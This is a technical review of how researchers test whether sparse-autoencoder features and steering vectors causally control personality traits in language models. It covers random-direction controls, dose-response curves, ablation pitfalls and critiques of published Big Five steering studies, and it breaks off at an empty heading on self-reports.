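Suppose a judge rates extraversion from 1 to 5. Replies average 3.0 normally and 3.8 when researchers amplify an extraversion feature, a gain of 0.8. Adding random vectors of the same length raises the score by 0.5 on average, perhaps because any strong disturbance makes the model chattier. Only 0.3 of the gain is then specific to the feature.

Whether 0.3 is meaningful depends on how much the gains from random directions vary. If their standard deviation is 0.2, about 7% of random directions would do at least as well as the feature. If it is 0.05, practically none would. Testing a single random direction cannot distinguish these cases. Even if the feature beats all 20 random directions in a test, the p-value is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

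Random directions are also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the feature and may have little effect on later layers, so two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead adjusts the strength of each direction until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

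They tested a difference-in-means direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each of three kinds:

| Control | Score that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real direction's 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| The same recipe with the positive and negative examples swapped at random within pairs | 4.12 | 4 |

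The real direction stood out clearly from random directions but much less from the swapped ones, where it missed the researchers' strict 1% threshold. But some of the swapped directions were partial copies of the real one. About a quarter had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. SAE features have a similar problem, because another feature from the same layer may point in nearly the same direction. Researchers should therefore report how similar the controls are to the feature.

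Other features from the same SAE make a good control because the SAE also learned them from real activations. Liu and Deng used such features as controls in their ablations, but chose ones without coherent output words, which made a large difference likely. A feature for cheerfulness or informal speech would be a stricter control for an extraversion feature. If the extraversion feature raised the extraversion score by 0.8 and the control raised it by 0.7, only 0.1 of the increase would be specific to extraversion.

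The comparison with random features needs to be repeated for each task. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a test of whether steering made a target answer more likely at any point in the text. In one set of prompts, the chosen features succeeded 92% of the time and random ones 29%. In a replication with prompts about books, the figures were 92% and 89%, because the small set of possible answers made success easy.

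### Dose and side effects

A dose-response curve shows the trait score at many steering strengths. If a feature controls a trait, the score should rise smoothly at first and fall when the sign is reversed. Luo and colleagues found nearly symmetrical effects, with +4.23 for their direction and −3.90 for its reverse. At high strengths the score usually drops again. Bas and Novak found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Reporting only the best strength hides this trade-off. It also favours scores that were high by chance, unless the researchers measure the effect again on new questions.

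A steering test can also fail because the sign is wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a toy model where the direction matched to a concept pointed the opposite way from it. The code always pushed in the positive direction, and the measured effect was exactly zero until the researchers corrected the sign.

Measuring unrelated outcomes shows whether an effect is narrow. One measure from the same paper is the change in the target divided by the average change in everything else, where a ratio near 1 means general disruption. For extraversion, researchers could measure the other four Big Five traits as well as sentence length, exclamation marks and refusals. Some overlap is acceptable because outgoing people tend to sound cheerful, but a feature that raises every positive trait equally probably represents positive language.

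The effect of steering on general ability needs a separate test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, using difference-in-means directions. Raj chose the strongest setting that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions. There, 37.5% of the settings changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, and 72.7% did so with a limit of three points. The learned directions clearly outperformed random, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls, so the effects were specific. However, some settings that passed harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks, and effects on multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text.

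### Steering beyond natural strength

Steering often activates a feature much more strongly than ordinary text does. Templeton and colleagues held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its highest recorded strength, and Claude, which had suggested walking to a nearby grocery store, then suggested walking across a bridge to get there. This shows how the feature can affect Claude's answers, but at a strength it may never reach without steering.

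Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering on two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They gave each model prompts with scrambled examples, then tried to restore the right answer by adding a steering vector built from correct prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference in activations between scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. For reference, they also measured the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. The full-length vectors produced 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but only 0.7% and 1.7% when scaled down to the natural length.

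When the vectors had equal length, the other directions achieved at most 8.5% of the reference effect in Llama. In Qwen, a random direction achieved 17.5%, but three directions built from other contrasts or another task achieved 61% to 67%, more than the task's own vector. Testing only random directions would therefore have made the Qwen vector look specific. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results are weak evidence about typical cases. They do show that studies of traits should report steering strengths relative to the feature's natural range and check whether any effect remains within that range.

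### Words that do the work

A language model generates each word based partly on the words it has already generated. If steering a feature makes the word "party" more likely, the first sentence of a reply may be about a party, and the model will tend to continue in the same style. A judge then sees a consistently outgoing reply, even though the feature's only direct effect was to make a few words more likely.

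To test how much of a steering effect comes from the opening words, researchers can give the steered model's first sentence to an unsteered model as ordinary text. If the unsteered model's continuation scores 0.6 above normal and the steered model's 0.8 above, the opening words alone can produce most of the gain. Researchers can also steer the model while it continues a fixed, neutral opening, or compare the probabilities of accepting and declining an invitation before the model has written anything.

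Fixed answer options can also make a preference for a letter look like a preference for an answer's meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random directions across several answer formats. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and zero with the letters swapped. Steering probably favoured a particular letter as well as a particular meaning, and these effects cancelled out after the swap. Shih and colleagues also found that part of the effect stayed tied to a particular label after they changed what the labels meant. Researchers should therefore present a personality questionnaire's answer options in more than one order.

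### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Imperfect reconstruction can distort steering and ablation. For example, if a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is exactly 5 times that direction. If shrinkage lowers the feature's strength to 4, the SAE reconstructs (2.4, 3.2), leaving out (0.6, 0.8). When an edited reconstruction replaces the original activation, that missing part is lost, so the model may behave differently even if no feature changes.

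Adding only the change that the edit makes avoids this, for steering as well as ablation:

h' = h + D·(z' − z)

Here D contains the feature directions, and z and z' are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Guo and colleagues use this kind of edit, whereas Arad and colleagues' steering formula replaces the activation with the edited SAE reconstruction. Studies that replace the activation should include a run that uses the SAE's reconstruction without changing any feature, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

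Keeping the error can make ablation understate a feature's importance. In the example, removing the feature's contribution leaves (0.6, 0.8), a fifth of the original activation, pointing in exactly the direction the researchers wanted to remove. The model may still be able to use that remainder. Removing everything along the direction is a useful comparison, although it may also remove unrelated information.

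Even a larger SAE may miss some of what a model represents about a trait. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites evidence that reconstruction error levels off above zero as SAEs grow. The paper divides the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain into features the SAE lacks, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and error that it cannot. The missing information about a trait could be in any of these.

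### Why ablation can miss a real cause

An ablation test needs a model that already shows the behaviour, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. For extraversion, researchers can make the model outgoing with an instruction or a conversation, then remove the feature.

Backup pathways can hide a feature's effect when it is ablated. If either of two features is enough to make replies outgoing, researchers must ablate both to remove the behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a related case in which one attention layer had a larger effect after researchers disabled another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation can still find the most important parts of a model but may misjudge borderline ones.

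Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation was already present before the ablation. They had four models judge whether statements were true and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Other neurons and directions in later layers pushed against the answer, but less so as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to that signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it.

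Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 6. This drop correctly measures the neuron's total effect but understates its direct contribution, which is 10. The total effect is usually what matters when testing whether a trait feature changes behaviour.

The replacement value also matters, because setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt removes different amounts of its signal. Most SAE features are usually at zero, so zero is often a natural choice, but not for features that are almost always active. Ronge and colleagues found a feature with a label about climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens.

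### Does the model use the feature by itself?

Steering and ablation show what happens after an edit. To test natural mediation, which is whether a feature carries an effect in the unedited model, researchers start with something that changes the behaviour without an edit, such as an instruction to be outgoing. Suppose the instruction raises the extraversion score from 3.0 to 4.0 and a feature's average strength from 0 to 6. The researchers keep the instruction but hold the feature at 0. If the score falls to 3.7, about 0.3 of the 1.0 gain seems to pass through the feature. In the reverse test, they leave out the instruction and set the feature to 6, a strength the model reaches without an edit.

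Even this test can mislead. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 3 on outgoing text and 0 on other text, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on natural text, but a positive value would make the model write outgoing text. A feature that reads and writes along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is active on outgoing text because of the first number, and steering with it works because of the second. Ablating the feature on outgoing text changes (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5), which could make the output less outgoing. The feature therefore passes all the tests so far, although the model never uses the second number on natural text. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a published counterexample of this kind.

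Copying the whole activation would expose the problem. Replacing (0, 0) with (3, 0) does not change the output, because later layers do not use the first number. In a similar test by Shih and colleagues, copying the whole activation for the last token at one layer produced almost none of the reference effect, while the oversized steering vectors produced more than half. This makes it harder to assume that the vectors worked through a route the model normally uses, but it does not prove that they didn't, because the relevant information may be spread over other tokens or layers.

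*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. To test how often this produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. These were inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so they didn't change normal behaviour. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", a method that searches for a direction to change the answer relied on the most easily detected kinds of planted pathway for 81% to 100% of its successes. Standard measures of how unusual the edited activation looked detected these cases less well than guessing.

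In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one search method's successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons. The risk of relying on them is therefore greatest when researchers search for directions that change the output. Choosing a trait feature from hundreds of candidates by steering with each one is a mild form of this search.

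Shih and colleagues also give convincing evidence of natural use. They trained models to track a changing state and write it down after every move. They then edited the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

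A similar test could apply to traits. If a feature represents an outgoing character, raising it within its natural range should have effects that vary with the situation, so the model might accept a party invitation, speak up in a meeting or start a conversation with a stranger. A feature that only promotes party words would have much the same effect in every situation.

Attribution graphs can suggest which features to test. But they rely on estimates, and Lamsiyah and colleagues advise testing each proposed connection with an intervention.

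### A critical study of feature steering

Ronge and colleagues repeated the main demonstrations of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs for all 32 layers, and reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and did so more strongly when a sentence was more closely related to coffee. Amplifying the feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

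Other features were less reliable. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently responds to the letters "coff", so its activity and effect match each other but not its label. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths 2, 5 and 10. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but hot tea at 6 and 8.

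Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between related features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, but the intended feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, caused chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones. Arad and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest output scores in late layers. The results may differ because Arad and colleagues counted particular words, while Ronge and colleagues looked at whole passages.

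Ronge and colleagues chose which failures to present, so their examples cannot show how often steering fails. They also did not compare their features with random directions. The switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis, since any small change to the model's activations can alter which word it samples first, and the rest of the text follows from that word. They did not scale the steering strengths to each feature's natural range, which may partly explain why the best strength differs between features.

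Even so, the examples show that neither a plausible label nor a single successful demonstration is enough to establish that a feature causes a behaviour. Ronge and colleagues conclude that AI safety research should prioritise predicting a feature's effects on output over interpreting its activity. That makes sense for controlling a model, but a claim that a feature represents a personality trait requires evidence about both its activity and its effects.

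### Tests for a trait or expertise feature

1. **Activity:** Is the feature more active on new texts that show the trait or expertise, including texts without its typical words?
2. **Specificity:** Does steering with it raise the score more than many random directions and related features that disturb the model equally?
3. **Dose:** Does the score rise with strength and fall with the opposite sign, and does the effect start within the feature's natural range?
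4. **Side effects:** What happens to other traits, fluency, relevance and general ability?
5. **Words:** Does the effect remain when the reply has a neutral opening, and when the outcome is a choice instead of a style?
6. **Removal:** Does ablating the feature, or a group of related features, reduce behaviour that the model already shows?
7. **Natural use:** Does an ordinary cause, such as an instruction, work partly through the feature?

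## What do features linked to the Big Five traits do when they are changed?

When researchers amplify an SAE feature linked to a Big Five trait, the model's score on that trait usually rises. Openness is the main exception. It is unclear how much of the change is specific to the feature, because none of the SAE studies so far compared its features with random directions or reported the effect of removing a feature.

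### Background factors in 2024

In an early study, *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) steered models with features for a person's circumstances instead of features for traits. They thought that no single SAE feature defined a trait such as agreeableness, and they started from the theory that upbringing, education and wealth shape personality. They searched the SAEs of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for features that were active on phrases like "Affluent upbringing" and inactive on descriptions of poverty.

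The effect of steering was measured with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the Dark Triad. Each question describes a situation and offers two answers typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. Steering with background features moved trait scores by up to 52.5 points in the smaller model but by no more than 7.1 in the larger one.

Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more stable personalities. But they steered the smaller model at layer 12 with a strength of 200 and the larger one at layer 31 with a strength of 800, without scaling either strength to the size of the activations. The steering may have been relatively weaker in the larger model, or applied too late in the network to have much effect. The larger model's answers also changed erratically with strength. In one example, it answered "no" to a yes-or-no question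 at strengths of 100 to 400, "yes" at 600 and 800, and "no" again from 1,000 upwards.

### One feature per trait

In *Mechanistic Knobs* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues found single features that shift trait scores in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. From the features that passed their filter, they picked one per trait, all in layers 6 to 13. They then shifted the model's activations along each feature's direction by 5 or −5 times the feature's highest recorded strength and gave the model TRAIT questions.

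The trait score is the share of usable answers that fit a high scorer. For comparison, the researchers also tried a prompt describing the personality and a difference-in-means direction. Each cell below gives the score when they tried to raise the trait, then the score when they tried to lower it:

| Trait | Unsteered | SAE feature | Prompt | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 / 0.628 | 0.758 / 0.610 | 0.807 / 0.422 |
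| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 / 0.829 | 0.861 / 0.822 | 0.715 / 0.763 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 / 0.397 | 0.572 / 0.215 | 0.295 / 0.143 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 / 0.102 | 0.221 / 0.126 | 0.929 / 0.127 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 / 0.516 | 0.616 / 0.403 | 0.614 / 0.352 |

All five features moved the score in the intended direction, whether the aim was to raise or lower it. The TRAIT questions were not used to select the features, so this is a fair test on new material. Of the three methods, only changing the SAE feature raised conscientiousness.

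The conscientiousness effect looks small mainly because the unsteered score was already high. Steering closed 27% of the gap between the unsteered score and 1, similar to agreeableness (27%) and neuroticism (29%). It closed 39% of the gap for extraversion and 5% for openness. If the 8,000 questions are divided evenly among the eight traits, each openness score is based on about 950 usable answers. The difference of 0.027 between the raised and lowered openness scores would then be barely larger than its standard error of about 0.023, so it could easily be chance.

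Some of the other shifts might come from general disruption. A model that picked answers at random would score about 0.5 on every trait, so any intervention that makes answers more random should raise neuroticism and lower conscientiousness. About 80% of the answers would have to become random to explain the whole rise in neuroticism, which seems unlikely. Randomness can't explain the fall in neuroticism to 0.102 under negative steering, because that shift moves away from 0.5. For conscientiousness, the rise to 0.904 is better evidence than the fall to 0.829, since the prompt and the difference in means lowered the score even when the researchers were trying to raise it.

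It is also unclear how strongly the researchers changed the features. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, from July 2026, Zhang and colleagues report the same five features and the same TRAIT scores as the January paper, but give α as 1 and −1. The sample outputs also match word for word, but are labelled ±5 in the January paper and ±1 in the July one. One of the papers must have the scale wrong. If α was 1, the change was about as large as the feature's strongest natural activity. If it was 5, the change was far outside the natural range. A negative change is unnatural in either case, because an SAE feature's strength never falls below zero.

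The July paper reinterprets the January results using a theory from personality psychology in which people, situations and behaviours are understood through one another. Its numbers match those from January, so it is not a replication. It also explains how the researchers scored the answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an option, and an automatic extractor marked incoherent or unclear answers as unusable.

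### Unusable answers

Zhang and colleagues' main argument for using SAE features is that the features change the trait without damaging the answers. With the features, 94% to 99% of answers were usable, compared with about 96% to 98% without steering. When neuroticism was steered with the difference in means, only 14% of answers were usable when raising the trait and 28% when lowering it. One reply kept repeating a statement about feeling "stuck in this situation". The neuroticism score of 0.929 is therefore based on about one question in seven, and those questions may not be typical.

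The paper reports that about 20% of questions became unanswerable for both conscientiousness and extraversion, but its figures show a 20% loss only when conscientiousness was lowered. The losses from raising conscientiousness and from raising or lowering extraversion were 7%, 8% and 14%, in no particular order. For agreeableness and openness, the difference in means changed the score more than the SAE feature did and left at least 94% of answers usable.

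The comparison also puts the difference in means at a disadvantage. The researchers tested many SAE features at several strengths before choosing one, but they applied the difference in means only at the chosen feature's layer and at a single strength, 2, taken from earlier work. A difference in means that ruins the output at strength 2 might work well at 0.5 or in another layer.

Results from other models suggest that tuning matters. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measured steering strength in units of half the distance between the average activations for a trait and for its opposite, and raised the strength until the text was no longer fluent. At the best settings, steering with differences in means did better than the same kind of personality prompt on open-ended questions in 11 of the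 14 models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in 13 models.

The fluency test is a classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, so it can fail to flag text that is grammatical but off topic. In one example, a model steered with a sadism vector wrote a fluent essay on *Finding Nemo* in which Nemo's father enjoys the suffering of his captives. The model gave the trait to a character instead of treating the user sadistically, and a judge that only checks the text for signs of sadism could miss the difference.

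### Do the side effects match human psychology?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the features affect social skills. They used SocialEval, a benchmark that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built from 153 hand-written branching stories. In the part they used, the model reads a scene and picks the line of dialogue that shows a particular ability, such as anger management, from several plausible lines. The 2,493 questions cover 32 abilities.

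Zhang and colleagues say the gains and losses closely match what psychologists have found in people, and they call this match "functional faithfulness". The table compares each of the 13 changes listed in their summary with the scores they report for positive steering. The teamwork score comes from the July paper.

| Feature raised | Ability | Claimed change | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
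| Agreeableness | Anger management | Up | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Agreeableness | Ethical competence | Up | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | Up | 0.571 | 0.618 |
| Conscientiousness | Goal regulation | Up | 0.389 | Not listed |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | Up | 0.447 | 0.521 |
| Extraversion | Teamwork | Up | 0.611 | 0.569 |
| Extraversion | Detail management | Down | 0.500 | 0.412 |
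| Neuroticism | Goal regulation | Down | 0.389 | 0.352 |
| Neuroticism | Rule-following | Down | 0.561 | 0.464 |
| Neuroticism | Creative skill | Up | 0.633 | 0.724 |
| Openness | Creative skill | Up | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Openness | Adaptability | Up | 0.614 | 0.632 |
| Openness | Responsibility management | Down | 0.571 | 0.509 |

Eight of the 13 scores changed as the paper claims, three did not change, one moved in the opposite direction and one is missing. The claimed benefits of agreeableness appear only in comparison with negative steering, which lowered the anger management score to 0.294. The openness feature did not change the creative skill score, although the paper calls this the most notable improvement. The neuroticism feature did raise the creative skill score.

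Many of these changes involve very few questions. All the scores for organisational skill are multiples of one eleventh, so the test probably had only 11 questions on it. The extraversion feature's gain in that skill, from 0.545 to 0.636, would then be one extra correct answer. The openness feature's gain in adaptability also fits one extra correct answer out of 57 questions.

The choice of abilities makes the match look better than it is. The tables show only "characteristic" results, which in the January paper cover 10 to 16 of the 32 abilities for each trait. The table for conscientiousness lists 11 abilities, all of which improved, but it omits organisation, detail management, goal regulation and rule-following, which would be the most useful to see. A stronger test would have psychologists predict the direction of change for all 32 abilities before anyone saw the results.

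Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because SocialEval tests whether the model can recognise an ability. An anxious person may know which reply is calm and still be unable to give it. Human studies of personality also mostly compare different people, so even if agreeable people tend to manage anger better, making one person more agreeable might not improve their anger management, let alone their ability to recognise it in a story.

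Raising the agreeableness, extraversion or neuroticism feature lowered the scores for both detail management and goal regulation, and lowering any of the three raised both scores. In people, high neuroticism tends to go with low agreeableness, so one would not expect these features to have such similar effects. The effects may be similar because all three features promote emotional language over matter-of-fact language. Like the agreeableness feature, the other two often peak on emotional words, such as "enthusiasm" and "joy" for extraversion and "feel" and "overwhelmed" for neuroticism. Changing a feature for emotional language in general would be a useful control.

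*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found different side effects when it compared task performance under high and low settings of each trait. Openness and extraversion had the largest effects, at about 12%, and neuroticism had the smallest and least consistent, at 4%. But in the SocialEval results, the neuroticism feature affected a wide range of abilities. The tasks differ, so both results can be right. However, both papers say their findings agree with theories of human personality, which suggests that these theories are flexible enough to fit many outcomes.

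In the July paper's SocialEval tables, the scores for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversational skill and persuasive skill are identical for extraversion and neuroticism, to four decimal places and in both directions. This is probably a copying error, because in January those rows appeared only in the extraversion table.

### Steering with many features at once

Courtis and Hu steered the same DeepSeek model with groups of features. They used a different SAE, which covers only layer 19 and has 32,768 features. For each trait, they raised features that were more active on high-trait status updates and lowered features that were more active on low-trait ones:

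h' = h + α₊·Σ|Δzᵢ|·uᵢ + α₋·Σ|Δzⱼ|·uⱼ

Here *u* is a feature's direction scaled to length 1, and |Δz| is the difference in its strength between high-trait and low-trait updates. The first sum runs over the features to raise and the second over those to lower, with α₋ negative. Features with a larger difference therefore get a larger push.

This leaves four settings to choose, namely how many features to raise, how many to lower, and how strongly to do each. Courtis and Hu first tried five values of each between 0 and 25, which gives 625 combinations, then searched near the best one. They scored each combination by using an embedding model to measure how similar its text was to sample texts for the trait, then subtracting half the relative loss on MMLU.

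Similarity to sample texts is a weak measure of personality because, as Courtis and Hu point out, a text can score highly by discussing a trait without showing it. Steering the model away from openness produced text more similar to the openness samples than steering towards it did. Courtis and Hu suggest that openness might show partly in what a text leaves out, but the measure may not work for this trait.

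They therefore also asked judges to compare texts. A judge saw a steered and an unsteered journal entry and chose the one that showed more of the trait. The language models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did this, and so did people:

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

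The percentages in the table appear to be the share of trials passed, not the share of correct choices. Each trial had 20 comparisons and counted as passed if the judge chose the steered text in more than 80% of them, or at least 17. A judge who guessed would pass about 0.1% of trials, so 30% is far better than chance. If all comparisons were equally difficult, a judge would need to choose correctly about 82% of the time to pass half the trials, and about 92% of the time to pass 94% of them. The 80% cut-off therefore makes the difference between openness and conscientiousness look much larger than it probably was.

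The high figures for conscientiousness may partly reflect the topic of the text. The description given to the judges included "work-related experiences", and in one steered entry the writer stares at "spreadsheets and spreadsheets". A judge could choose that entry because it is about office work. Asking the model to write about a holiday would help separate the trait from the topic.

Strong steering made the text incoherent. In a test on neuroticism, Courtis and Hu kept the negative push at −8 and increased the positive one. At 10, the writer worried about paying bills. At 20, the text was still readable, but the writer was making a practical plan for dealing with problems at work. At 30, the text broke down into fragments about an assistant's reply. The best settings for openness and neuroticism were close to 20, which leaves little margin before the text becomes incoherent.

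### Does the number of features show how a trait is stored?

The search selected 25 features to raise for openness and 9 for extraversion. Courtis and Hu think this suggests that the model represents openness with many features and extraversion with only a few. They connect this with the idea that openness is a more varied trait in people, though they say more work is needed to confirm it.

The numbers are weak evidence for this. Openness used 25 features, the upper limit of the first search, so its count may partly reflect that limit. Including the features used to lower each trait also changes the comparison. Conscientiousness then has 39 features, 18 to raise it and 21 to lower it, even though it was the easiest trait to detect, while Extraversion has 13.

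The weighting also means that adding more features may hardly change the intervention. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and the largest difference |Δz| is 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. The sum of the first 9 weighted directions has a length of 1.24, and the sum of the first 25 has a length of 1.27. The extra 16 features add only about 2% to the length, so a small random change in the score could determine whether 9 or 25 features are selected.

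A trait may also need many features because none of them works well. Openness was the hardest trait to detect, and its similarity scores went in the opposite direction to the one expected, so the search had little useful information to guide it. Even a reliable count would depend partly on the SAE, because a larger SAE may split one feature into several. Zhang and colleagues raised extraversion substantially in the same language model with a single feature from another SAE.

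Researchers could test the claim about storage by repeating the search with new random samples and with SAEs of several sizes. The claim would be much more plausible if openness consistently needed more features than extraversion and if adding features kept improving the result on new texts.

### Does changing one trait move the others?

The SAE studies of trait features do not show whether changing a feature for one trait also affects the others, because they score only the trait they are trying to change. Zhang and colleagues steered with five features in two directions and report 10 scores. Scoring all five traits each time would have given 50. Courtis and Hu say they did not measure effects on other traits but expect to find some.

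Their sample texts suggest the same. When they lowered extraversion, the model wrote as someone who was exhausted, "stuck in this cycle", and longing to be happy again. That sounds at least as much like high neuroticism as like introversion, since an introvert might be content. When they raised extraversion, the model wrote as someone who used a blog as a creative outlet, which could easily be read as openness.

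Measurements with other kinds of directions do show spillover. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues used contrasting prompts to build directions for temporary pressures. Steering the larger Gemma model towards striving for achievement raised both its conscientiousness and its neuroticism. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards a sense of competence lowered its agreeableness and openness.

Some spillover between traits would be reasonable, because the Big Five are correlated in people. One account groups them into two broader factors, stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). Blas and colleagues checked whether steering with differences in means reproduces this structure. The traits did move together, but not in the pattern the two factors predict.

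Frising and Balcells found that their five trait directions were nearly perpendicular, so a push along one hardly changes the activation along the others at that layer. This doesn't prevent spillover, because later layers can still turn a push towards introversion into gloomy text. The researchers also suggest that a trait may occupy a small group of directions instead of a single one. If so, a right angle between two averages is weak evidence that the traits are separate.

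### Do the studies agree?

The published results do not show whether the two research groups found the same trait features. Zhang and colleagues chose features in layers 6 to 13, while Courtis and Hu used only layer 19 and a different SAE, so the feature numbers are not comparable. Courtis and Hu chose a later layer because they expected early ones to represent mainly surface form, but the TRAIT results show that features in earlier layers can change which advice the model gives. Both groups used the same language model, so they could run the same texts through both SAEs and check which features are active together.

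Openness was the hardest trait to change in both cases. The problem more likely lies with the features or the way the researchers chose them. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models are already so open that there is little room for more, but without steering, this model chose the high-openness answer on TRAIT only 52% of the time, and a prompt could raise that to 62% or lower it to 40%.

Both groups compared steered with unsteered output, but neither used random directions or unrelated features from the same SAE as controls. Courtis and Hu included passages of random words, but only to show how low the similarity score can go. That control doesn't test whether pushing the model in an arbitrary direction would have a similar effect. They also describe an experiment in which they switch individual features on and off, but report results only for groups of features.

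Conscientiousness would be the easiest trait to test by ablation, because the unsteered model already chooses the high-trait answer 87% of the time. Researchers could remove the feature that Zhang and colleagues found and see whether the score drops. Negative steering is a different test, because it pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent.

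## Does changing a personality score change behaviour?

Personality questionnaires are useful because people's answers predict, at least weakly, what they do. If a model's answers don't predict its behaviour, steering with an extraversion feature could raise its questionnaire score but change only how it describes itself. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring the advice a model gives about described situations, but other steering studies rely on self-description. The evidence so far suggests that a model's self-description usually predicts its behaviour poorly.

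### What a questionnaire measures in a model

Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular group of people, and the meaning of a score depends on that calibration. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. In a simple model of a questionnaire, the answer to item *i* is

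Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly item i reflects it, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if these relationships are the same in every group. If λᵢ differs between people and language models, a person and a model with the same score may have different levels of the trait.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found large differences in how people and three models answered personality questionnaires. These questionnaires mix statements like "I am extraverted" with opposites like "I am introverted", and reverse the scores of the opposites. Both kinds should then give about the same average, as they did in a sample of about a million people. The models tended to agree with both kinds, which on a five-point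 scale left a gap of 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people, so it could still be due to chance.

The researchers also had the models answer as 100 different personas. The answers didn't group into five traits as people's answers do, yet standard reliability scores looked acceptable. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a test measures the right thing. All three models are old, and newer ones may agree less readily.

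Models may answer consistently because they recognise what a question is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models whether a given text measures a given trait. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the models averaged 0.83 for a common Big Five questionnaire and 0.09 for realistic replies to users' questions. People's ratings had linked those replies to particular traits and values.

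The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire without the obvious trait words, replacing "is talkative", for example, with a description of someone who keeps talking when everybody else has run out of things to say. The traits now explained 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%, where chance would give 9%. Much of the consistency therefore seems to come from surface cues. Steering with a trait-word feature could change the answer to "is talkative" without making the model talk more.

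### Self-reports compared with behaviour

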